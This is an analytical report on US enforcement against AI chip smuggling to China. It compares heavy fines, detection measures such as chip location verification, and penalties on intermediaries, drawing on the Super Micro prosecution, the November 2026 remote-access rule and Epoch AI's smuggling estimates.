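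The negative results for inspections may arise because regulators tend to inspect companies they already suspect, so heavily inspected companies will often have more violations even if inspections work. Simpson and colleagues also conjectured that regulation provokes defiance beyond some point. They acknowledged that most of the studies could not establish whether the enforcement or the behaviour came first. Where they could compare research designs, non-experimental studies found stronger deterrent effects than experiments did. Some studies measured only what respondents said they would do in an imagined situation.

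The Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, which rates methods of crime prevention, rated corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective" based on this review. That rating is harsher than the review itself. The site relied on three of the company-level averages and left out the large difference between groups for regulatory policy and the result for combinations.

Most of the same team later published a smaller analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single interventions, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and that effect was inconsistent. Combinations of interventions had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. *What Works?* recommended regular inspections along with cooperation and education for the industry, and expected a mix of methods to achieve the most. Because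 the two analyses share authors and drew on the same research, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

Schell-Busey and colleagues compared their preferred mixture to the "responsive regulation" of the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator begins with advice and persuasion and moves on to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if the company keeps breaking the rules. The threat of each step gives the company a reason to cooperate at the one before. This approach keeps the ruinous penalty but assumes that the regulator is in regular contact with the companies it oversees. For BIS, the first step could be a warning letter or a visit, and the last a denial order. A strategy of a few very large fines with little contact in between would lack the earlier steps.

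Schell-Busey and colleagues also cited an example from policing, Boston's Operation Ceasefire. Police called in members of violent gangs and told them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole group. This combined certainty and severity of punishment for one narrowly defined offence. Nagin considers such programmes promising, but notes that later estimates of the effect of a similar one in High Point, North Carolina, were much more modest than the striking early results.

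### Concealment and honest mistakes

Another objection to heavy fines is that they give violators a reason to hide better. Suppose a smuggler sells chips for $20 million. The highest civil fine for that sale is $40 million today, and Keith Self's bill would raise it to $80 million. The smuggler has a 10% chance of being punished, but can halve it by spending $3 million on front companies, false labels and forged paperwork. The table shows the smuggler's expected cost under the present rules and two possible reforms.

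| | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | $4 million | $5 million |
| Fine doubled | $8 million | $7 million |
| Chance of punishment doubled | $8 million | $7 million |

Under the present rules, concealment costs a smuggler more than it saves. Raising either the fine or the detection rate makes concealment worthwhile, and the smuggler's expected cost then rises to $7 million instead of the $8 million that the simple formula predicts. Concealment therefore reduces the effect of both reforms equally, without cancelling it.

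The reforms differ in how many smugglers are caught. The chance of punishment was 10% before either reform. After the smuggler takes precautions, it falls to 5% if the fine is doubled but returns to 10% if detection is doubled. An agency that relies on heavier fines may therefore see fewer cases, which is a problem because that strategy needs a steady supply of them. Concealment is a stronger reason to favour detection if officials can find methods that smugglers cannot easily defeat by spending more.

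Heavy penalties do less to prevent mistakes. A company that believes a sale is lawful sees almost no chance of being punished for it, and a larger fine doesn't change that. Applied Materials was in roughly this position when its staff used the wrong legal test. BIS also pursues what Camille Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, calls "highly technical compliance issues". Edwards's examples are record-keeping and de minimis calculations, which determine whether a foreign-made product contains enough American content to fall under US rules.

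Defenders of large fines can reply that a company's ignorance is partly its own choice. The prospect of losing $252 million gives other manufacturers a good reason to get a second legal opinion before moving work abroad. But companies also need somebody to ask, and the government has become less available. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials in March 2025 that he wanted much more enforcement against China and fewer conversations with industry. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes penalties rising while government training and outreach slow down, which leaves companies more dependent on their own compliance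 programmes. Newsroom America, a news site, reports a CSIS estimate that fines have reached three times their recent average.

Some of these mistakes would be cheap to prevent. A guidance document like the one BIS issued in May on Chinese companies' subsidiaries can prevent violations that no fine would have, if companies read it. Guidance would not stop a smuggler who relabels chips as adapters. It is unclear how many chip violations are honest errors, but the large smuggling indictments all allege deliberate deception.

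### What it would take to catch more chip smugglers

People who favour detection want more export control officers, chips that can confirm where they are, and rewards for informants.

Policing research suggests sending extra officers to the places where violations are concentrated. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police, and extra patrols at such places worked well. Chip diversion may be similarly concentrated, as the alleged schemes have repeatedly involved Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Inspectors could focus on new data centres and little-known distributors there, preferably before the goods ship. The comparison is imperfect because a smuggling network can register a front company in another country within weeks, whereas crime in the patrol studies did not simply move nearby.

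Better tools could help too. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022) urged BIS to use every available means to make its staff more productive. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that BIS cannot keep up with the current scale of diversion and that chips should therefore be able to verify their own location.

The simplest way to verify a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server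 in Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A chip that is disconnected from the internet will not reply, which does not prove diversion, but inspectors will know which customer to visit.

BIS now has to find a diverted server somewhere in Asia through inspections, tips or luck. With verification, it could start from a list of chips that had failed to respond. False names and relabelled boxes would not help the smuggler, so concealment would be less effective against verification than against other kinds of detection. Someone could still try to extract a chip's key or tamper with its software.

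The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require something of this sort, but how much it would require is uncertain. An amendment with the same purpose, offered to that year's House defence bill and published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" in controlled chips before export. The version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It would require reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", and would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose to accept periodic audits at the buyer's site. A chip security amendment of June 2026, also published by the House Rules Committee (2026), begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies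 to adopt them.

Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic". If a data centre knows roughly when the auditors are coming, it can move the evidence or borrow chips to fill an empty rack. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise for this reason. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the argument is sound. It also fits Nagin's findings, since an offender who can predict the inspection has little to fear between visits.

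The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued in March 2026 that the technology was not ready, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But in November, Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his description.

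By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip measures that senators planned to add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. According to Hamza Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text.

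Rewards for informants have attracted less attention. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a whistleblower bill in April, but the July list of three measures did not include it.

Informants are useful because even a well-concealed scheme needs people to carry it out. The alleged Gatekeeper network paid warehouse workers to replace labels, and any of them could have called the authorities. If the reward were a share of the penalty, larger fines would also give informants more reason to come forward. An informant who received 20% of a $40 million fine would earn $8 million, and under the higher ceiling in Self's bill the reward could reach $16 million. Smugglers would then have more reason to fear their own staff, which partly answers the objection that heavy fines encourage concealment. The agency would also receive many mistaken or malicious tips and would need investigators to sort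 through them.

### What these measures would cost

Defenders of large penalties reply that all this takes money and time. Officers need salaries, security clearances, language skills and the consent of the countries where they work. Location verification would start up to a year after the bill became law, and would do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered. The government would also need an office to handle informants. Without any of this, an agency can impose a larger fine on the next company it finds in violation. The penalty on Applied Materials was larger than the budget increase that BIS has requested for 2027, although money from fines normally goes to the Treasury rather than the agency.

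Nagin argues against severity partly because long prison sentences are expensive and prevent few crimes. He recommends moving money from prisons to policing. Fines are cheap to collect, so a deterrent effect too small to justify another decade of imprisonment might easily justify a larger fine. But Nagin's evidence gives Congress little reason to lengthen the 20-year maximum sentence for smugglers.

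Once a server has reached a Chinese data centre, the United States is unlikely to get it back, and fining the seller two years later does not stop the buyer from training models with it. An inspection before shipment, or a chip that fails to respond to a check soon after delivery, gives officials a chance to stop the rest of the order. Large fines can prevent deliveries only by deterring the sale, so their value depends more heavily on whether sellers respond to them.

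## The case for penalising the companies that chips pass through

Supporters of a third position accept that penalties have to deter the sale itself, but focus on the sellers that penalties can reach. People who smuggle chips for a living often own little, and they can close one company and register another. Server makers, distributors and data-centre operators have assets, lenders and customers to keep, and they will still need American chips in five years. Supporters would therefore impose large penalties on these intermediaries when they let diverted chips through, and leave the smugglers mainly to criminal prosecutors. The penalties would still be few, and they would be meant to make companies do the checking that BIS lacks the staff to do.

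### Violators who cannot pay

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when a court can order it to pay but nobody can collect the money. In a 1986 article, Steven Shavell argued that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause treat their own assets as the most they can lose, so they take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity. The front company with $15 million is an extreme case because its owners intend the harm, but Shavell's reasoning also covers small, lawful businesses.

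Suppose a distributor can spend $2 million on customer checks. Without them, there is a 20% chance that a buyer diverts its servers and BIS traces the sale back to the distributor. With them, the chance is 2%. The fine is $40 million. A distributor with $100 million in assets expects to lose $8 million without the checks and $2.8 million with them, including what they cost, so it pays for them. A distributor with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it expects to lose $2 million without the checks and $2.2 million with them, and it skips them. Only a company with more than about $11 million at stake would choose to check.

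If BIS punishes only distributors that skipped the checks, a distributor that spends $2 million on them faces no penalty, and the checks become worthwhile for any company with more than $10 million. Shavell found more generally that a rule that punishes carelessness can motivate parties too poor to be motivated by a rule that punishes every harm, although neither works on a party with almost nothing.

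### Sellers as gatekeepers

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman described a way around this problem, also in 1986. A gatekeeper is a private party who can prevent an offence by refusing to cooperate with it, as a pharmacist can by refusing to fill a forged prescription. Gatekeeper liability would punish a pharmacist who filled it. Kraakman thought such liability made sense only when the offence is serious, punishing the offender is not enough to deter it, and gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to step in. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop an offender who is willing to try elsewhere, and the law must be able to make them detect the offence at a reasonable cost.

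US officials regard chip smuggling as serious, but the people behind it are hard to catch and often cannot be made to pay a penalty. Sellers have little commercial reason to intervene, since a server maker earns the same from a server that ends up in Shanghai as from one that stays in Kuala Lumpur. It is much less certain that sellers can stop a determined smuggler, or recognise one cheaply.

One recent prosecution suggests that sellers can sometimes stop smuggling. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes allegations that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, planning to route them through sham buyers in Thailand. Of these servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. A supplier's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, and that deal also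 failed. Prosecutors say the men discussed in a group chat how to persuade corporate compliance teams that the end users were Thai. The supplier's refusal kept the servers out of China, which a fine two years later could not have done. But this is one case, and outsiders cannot know how many similar orders suppliers approve.

Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to a bouncer, who decides once whether to let someone in, and others to a chaperone, who stays to watch. A distributor selling a pallet of servers is a bouncer, while a data-centre operator renting out computing power is a chaperone because it deals with its customer throughout the contract and has many chances to notice a lie. Nvidia also has some of a chaperone's power because it can withhold service and support, as it told Gerut it does for diverted systems. Losing that support matters more as systems become larger and harder to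 maintain.

### What each company stands to lose

The sanctions take different things from different parties along the route.

| Party | What a fine takes | What a denial order takes | Whom prison threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Profit, with ample assets to collect from | Nearly all foreign sales | Executives who knowingly approve a sale |
| Server maker | Profit, or capital if the order was very large | Foreign sales | Executives and sales staff |
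| Distributor | Possibly everything it owns | Its supply of American hardware | Owners and sales staff, if the US can arrest them |
| Data-centre operator | Buildings and equipment, if a court can reach them abroad | New chips and spare parts | Managers, if the US can arrest them |
| Broker | A commission, often already spent | Little, because a broker can use another name | The broker personally |
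| Shell company | Whatever remains in its bank account | Nothing its owners would miss | The people behind it |

A denial order does most to solve the judgment-proof problem for distributors and data-centre operators. Suppose a distributor owns $10 million and earns $4 million a year from selling American servers. If it expects ten more years of that business and discounts future profits by 10% a year, those profits are worth about $25 million today. BIS cannot collect them as a fine, but it can take them away with a denial order, which raises the distributor's potential loss to about $35 million. In the earlier example, that would be enough to make the checks worthwhile. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) similarly says that data-centre operators are expected to uphold American national-security rules in return for access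 to controlled technology.

A shell company has no such future to protect, so only the people behind it can lose anything, and only if the authorities can identify and arrest them.

Chip designers have the most money and can cut off supply to everyone below them, but they deal directly with only some of the companies that handle their products. They may also have strong reasons not to look closely at a large customer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the month after BIS asked for its sales records. If the request prompted that decision, an inquiry was enough to change Nvidia's behaviour without any penalty, though BIS would still have to know which customer to ask about.

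How much a chip designer or distributor owes people harmed further down the chain is still in dispute. Ukrainian citizens injured in Russian air strikes have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies wrongly allowed their components to reach Russian weapons. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales themselves. Gerut reported in May 2026 that the judge would soon hear arguments.

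### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro prosecution involves nearly every party in the table. The Justice Department announced charges against three people in March 2026, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the server maker, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

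Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. The Southeast Asian company then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The widely reported figure of about $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the company bought in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors' announcement gives a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China.

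The alleged conspirators had to satisfy Super Micro's compliance team, and the indictment describes a long effort to deceive it. They allegedly supplied false records naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user, and set out non-working replicas in a warehouse for Super Micro's audit in August 2025 because the real servers had already gone to China. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, Sun helped stage replicas again in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect.

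Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, though the only source for the new date is *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court.

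An indictment unsealed on 8 December accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring on Megaspeed's behalf to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) describes the indictment as an expansion of the Super Micro case.

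Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company says it is cooperating and told Reuters that the indictment had not affected its business. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, reports that an investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. She also reports a grand jury subpoena covering its compliance programme and internal controls, and inquiries from BIS, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and foreign authorities. In November shareholders sued, alleging that a former senior executive must have known about the sales (Morales, 2026, *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew*). The inquiries and the lawsuit put pressure on the company, but nine months after the first arrests no American agency had made it pay anything for the diverted servers.

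### Who could have been deterred

A fine could have done little harm to the Southeast Asian buyer if, as prosecutors say, its main role in this trade was to pass servers along. Sun risked prison, since the three original charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years, but his plea means that he went ahead anyway. He may have thought he was very unlikely to be caught, or expected a much shorter sentence.

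If a jury convicts Liaw, his case will be evidence against the idea that people with a position to protect are easy to deter. He sat on the board of Super Micro, which he had helped to found in 1993. He had also seen the consequences of an investigation. According to Gerut, he left the company during an accounting inquiry that preceded SEC charges, which Super Micro settled in 2020 for $17.5 million. He returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023.

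Super Micro is a more promising target than any of the people, because it controlled what an order needed before it could ship. Its weaknesses were already known. After its auditor EY resigned, the board commissioned an inquiry, whose scope included export controls, that found lapses in following the company's own procedures. The inquiry held responsible the finance chief, who was also the chief compliance officer. In late 2024 the company promised to start looking for a new finance chief immediately, but it did not appoint one until October 2026. Fear of a very large fine might have led the board to move faster and to give compliance to someone without another demanding job.

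The audit also came too late, because by August 2025 at least $510 million worth of servers had been gone for three months. A seller worried about its own liability could have delivered a new customer's order in stages and inspected each batch, running and connected, before releasing the next. Conspirators could stage replicas for one visit, but passing them off as a working data centre month after month would have been much harder.

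BIS could still try to fine the company. American law generally holds a company responsible for offences its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, and these sales brought Super Micro revenue. The maximum civil fine for the $510 million alone would be $1.02 billion. Super Micro would presumably reply that the accused deceived it and that it audited the buyer. Other server makers will learn from BIS's response whether an audit is enough to protect them.

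### What the November 2026 rule requires

The government can punish gatekeepers only for failing in a duty, and until recently overseas data centres had few duties. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent thousands of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

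The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies above roughly 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

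In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller that ignores signs that a customer is implausible can therefore be liable without proof that it knew the truth. The rule also directs data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them, directly or through other companies. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) had already advised exporters and resellers to investigate where their customers' corporate groups are headquartered.

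The duty continues after the sale. If an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is in effect the threat of a denial order, made to companies that are likely to want more chips.

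A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, whether or not they suspect the buyer. BIS can impose civil penalties on a seller that ships without one, even if the customer is honest, and does not have to prove intent. The requirement would have applied to the Southeast Asian purchases in the Super Micro case if the buyer was in one of these countries. Smugglers could still give BIS licensing officers the same false documents they gave the company.

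The licence requirement for the five countries exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sales. This spares American cloud companies much paperwork. But Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in an earlier case, was registered in Florida, so sellers will have to confirm that a buyer is a genuine business as well as American.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. In effect, the rule treats the Malaysian or Thai government as another gatekeeper that will keep needing American technology.

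The rule also requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls, and it leaves designers in restricted countries with fewer ways to prove otherwise.

If BIS defined "robust" checking with a clear list of steps, a careful company would know that it was safe, and in Shavell's model that certainty made checks worthwhile for smaller distributors. A vague standard would give BIS more freedom to punish companies afterwards, but companies would have less reason to believe that diligence will protect them. Morrison Foerster says that the rule also makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

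### Employees who act against the company

A fine on the company does not directly deter a salesperson whose bonus depends on the order. The fine is usually expected to make the company supervise its staff more closely, but a badly designed one can lead it to supervise them less.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone on the sales staff knowingly makes an unlawful sale worth $50 million, and a 10% chance that officials discover it. With a maximum fine of $100 million, the company expects to pay $2 million a year. Audits costing $500,000 a year would cut the chance of such a sale to 5% and uncover any that still occurred. If the company reports what it finds and pays the full fine, its expected fine rises to $5 million, so the audits leave it worse off even though they prevent three-quarters of the violations. If disclosure instead cuts the fine by 80%, the company expects to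 pay $1.5 million, including the audits. That is less than the $2 million it expects to pay without them, so it has a reason to run them.

Penalties on intermediaries therefore depend on reliable leniency for companies that look for wrongdoing and report it, as Bosch did, and on prison for the individuals responsible. If leniency becomes automatic, a company can keep a weak compliance programme and blame a rogue employee each time. So officials have to judge whether the company's checks were serious, and BIS lacks the experienced investigators needed to do that.

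### Refusing lawful customers

A seller who fears the fine may refuse customers who have done nothing wrong, as banks have done under sanctions. On a $10 million order with a profit of $1 million, the maximum fine is $20 million, twice the price. A risk-neutral seller would refuse if it saw more than a 5% chance that the sale would lead to that fine. If officials caught every diversion and always fined the seller, the seller would turn away a group of buyers in which nearly 19 out of 20 were honest. Raising the maximum to four times the price would lower the cut-off to 2.5%.

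In practice the cut-off is less severe because officials catch only some diversions. The government could also accept some lost sales, especially where chips are scarce and another buyer is waiting. But a new Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre and has no trading history could still struggle to buy chips. The licence requirement could help such a company, because approval from BIS would reassure the seller, but only if BIS decides applications quickly. Punishing only sellers that skipped defined checks would also help, because a seller that had completed them could accept an unfamiliar customer without risking a ruinous penalty if that customer diverted the chips.

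### Smugglers who go elsewhere

If the largest server makers become strict, smugglers will look for smaller, less careful sellers. The men whose Thai order failed in 2023 allegedly tried again with another 500 servers. Small resellers have fewer assets, so this could shift diversion towards the companies that penalties affect least.

Nvidia and AMD design nearly all the advanced American chips that smugglers want, and every reseller gets its stock directly or indirectly from a larger company. If BIS also punished suppliers that sold to obviously careless resellers, large companies would have a reason to demand proper checks in their contracts and cut off resellers that failed them. A small reseller that BIS could never fine effectively might still fear losing its supplier. This approach would work less well for used chips, which data centres can sell years later to buyers that no designer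 or server maker has ever dealt with.

Customers could also avoid the new threshold by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That might be enough to run existing models for many users. Training a single large model this way is harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and the rule counts data centres that pool their work over a network as one.

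## How often smuggling is detected

All three positions start from the belief that the authorities catch few smugglers. That belief is hard to test because nobody can count the chips smuggled unnoticed. Any figure for the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists discover, therefore depends on an estimate of the total number smuggled.

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be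 more than half.

These figures cover only chips smuggled into China. Chinese companies could also use American chips lawfully, for example by renting them in foreign data centres, a practice that BIS restricted only in November. Chinese buyers also imported almost $18 billion of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Those H20s were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, a third of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. A Chinese company that trains a model on Nvidia chips may therefore not have broken any American rule.

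### How Epoch reached its figure

Epoch estimated total chip smuggling in two ways, one from evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains (diversion) and the other from evidence of chips on sale inside China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch estimated diversion from publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which it found in indictments and investigative journalism. Excluding attempts that Epoch knew had failed, the cases add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered schemes.

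Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 90% of the list, so the estimate depends heavily on Epoch's assumptions about them. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, as did between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Megaspeed appeared to be missing. If we take the midpoint in each case and apply Epoch's assumption that reports are about 80% accurate, about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain on the list. If those are a quarter of what smugglers moved, the total is 600,000. Epoch's own median for this method is lower, at 530,000, because it drew each input at random many times and took the middle result.

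Epoch assumed the 25% detection rate in this calculation, based partly on evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments too.

Chip smuggling may be detected less often than tax evasion and fraud. Tax authorities can check each taxpayer's return against records from employers and banks, whereas BIS receives no regular report of where a chip is after export. But AI servers are probably easier to trace than drugs, because they are expensive and come from a few manufacturers that keep sales records.

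Epoch also gives two ranges for the detection rate, a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Applied to the 150,000 H100-equivalents above, both ranges imply an upper estimate of 1.5 million in total, but the lower estimate is about 190,000 with the main text's range and 250,000 with the footnote's.

The resale estimate starts with the number of sellers in China. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Sellers can advertise because selling the chips is legal inside China. Epoch multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of annual sales per seller, then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without these sellers. For example, 100 sellers averaging 1,500 chips a year would sell 150,000. If that were 82% of the trade, Epoch's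 median estimate, the total would be about 183,000 chips a year.

The sales figures are very uncertain. Epoch's range for a typical seller is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The sales-based method produces a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch reached 660,000 by averaging the results of the two methods, with more weight on the diversion method.

The resale method does not use the detection rate, so it provides a rough check on Epoch's assumed rate. Dividing the 150,000 discovered H100-equivalents by the resale estimate of 700,000 gives 21%, close to that assumption. But the resale estimate's interval is consistent with detection rates from about 7% to 65%.

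CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives an earlier estimate for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy modest quantities from resellers, and through genuine cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on. Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000 chips, well within the CNAS range. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because Epoch took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their annual sales from CNAS. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure.

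CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Still, the listings make it hard to argue that smuggling is trivial. But the authorities learn little from seeing smuggled chips on sale, because a listing does not identify the American or Malaysian company that supplied them.

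### How much of the total US charges cover

The table groups the cases on Epoch's list by the legal action that followed.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | US charges in March and December 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | US charges against people accused of acting for it, none against the company |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | Probably the subject of fraud charges in Singapore |
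| Three brokers: Leslie Zhou, "Mike" and "William" | 9,200 | None known; the evidence comes from journalists |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | US guilty pleas in October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 126 | US charges, made public in November 2025 |
| A Shenzhen merchant and a college student | 21 | None known; the evidence comes from journalists |

Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. Epoch values the Aperia and Li Ming cases at $250 million and $140 million, which add up to the same amount, so they are probably the Singapore case.

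US prosecutors have brought charges over the Super Micro, Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor shipments, which together cover about 144,500 H100-equivalents, or 22% of Epoch's median estimate of the total. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of them. The other three cases cover about 3,500, or 0.5% of the total.

Even the 22% depends on counting all $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers as diverted, not just the $510 million worth that prosecutors specified in March. If the $510 million worth had the same mix of chips as the rest, it contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The next table shows how the share covered by US charges changes with which servers are counted and with the size of the total.

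| What counts as charged | Total of 290,000 | Total of 660,000 | Total of 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cases in full | 50% | 22% | 9% |
| Super Micro counted at $510 million | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Without Super Micro | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

One case, Super Micro, changes the middle figure about fortyfold. If investigators had missed it, the same method would have shown that US charges covered almost no smuggling. If they find another scheme of that size, the share will rise sharply again. Quoting a single detection rate as a stable feature of enforcement is therefore misleading.

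The share of smuggled chips that officials detect also differs from the chance that a particular smuggler is caught. Suppose one scheme moves 50,000 chips and 50 others move 1,000 each. If officials discover only the large one, they have detected half the chips but only one scheme in 51, or about 2%. Someone planning a small scheme would consider the 2% rate, even though the 50% rate is more relevant to limiting the computing power China obtains.

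Larger schemes are probably easier to discover, partly because they ship more often. Suppose each shipment has a 2% chance of exposing the scheme. Over thirty shipments, the chance of exposure rises to about 45%. Once a scheme is exposed, investigators can use invoices and bank transfers to find the shipments they missed. This supports Epoch's view that discovering smuggling is easier than stopping it, but smugglers can reduce their risk by closing a front company after a few orders.

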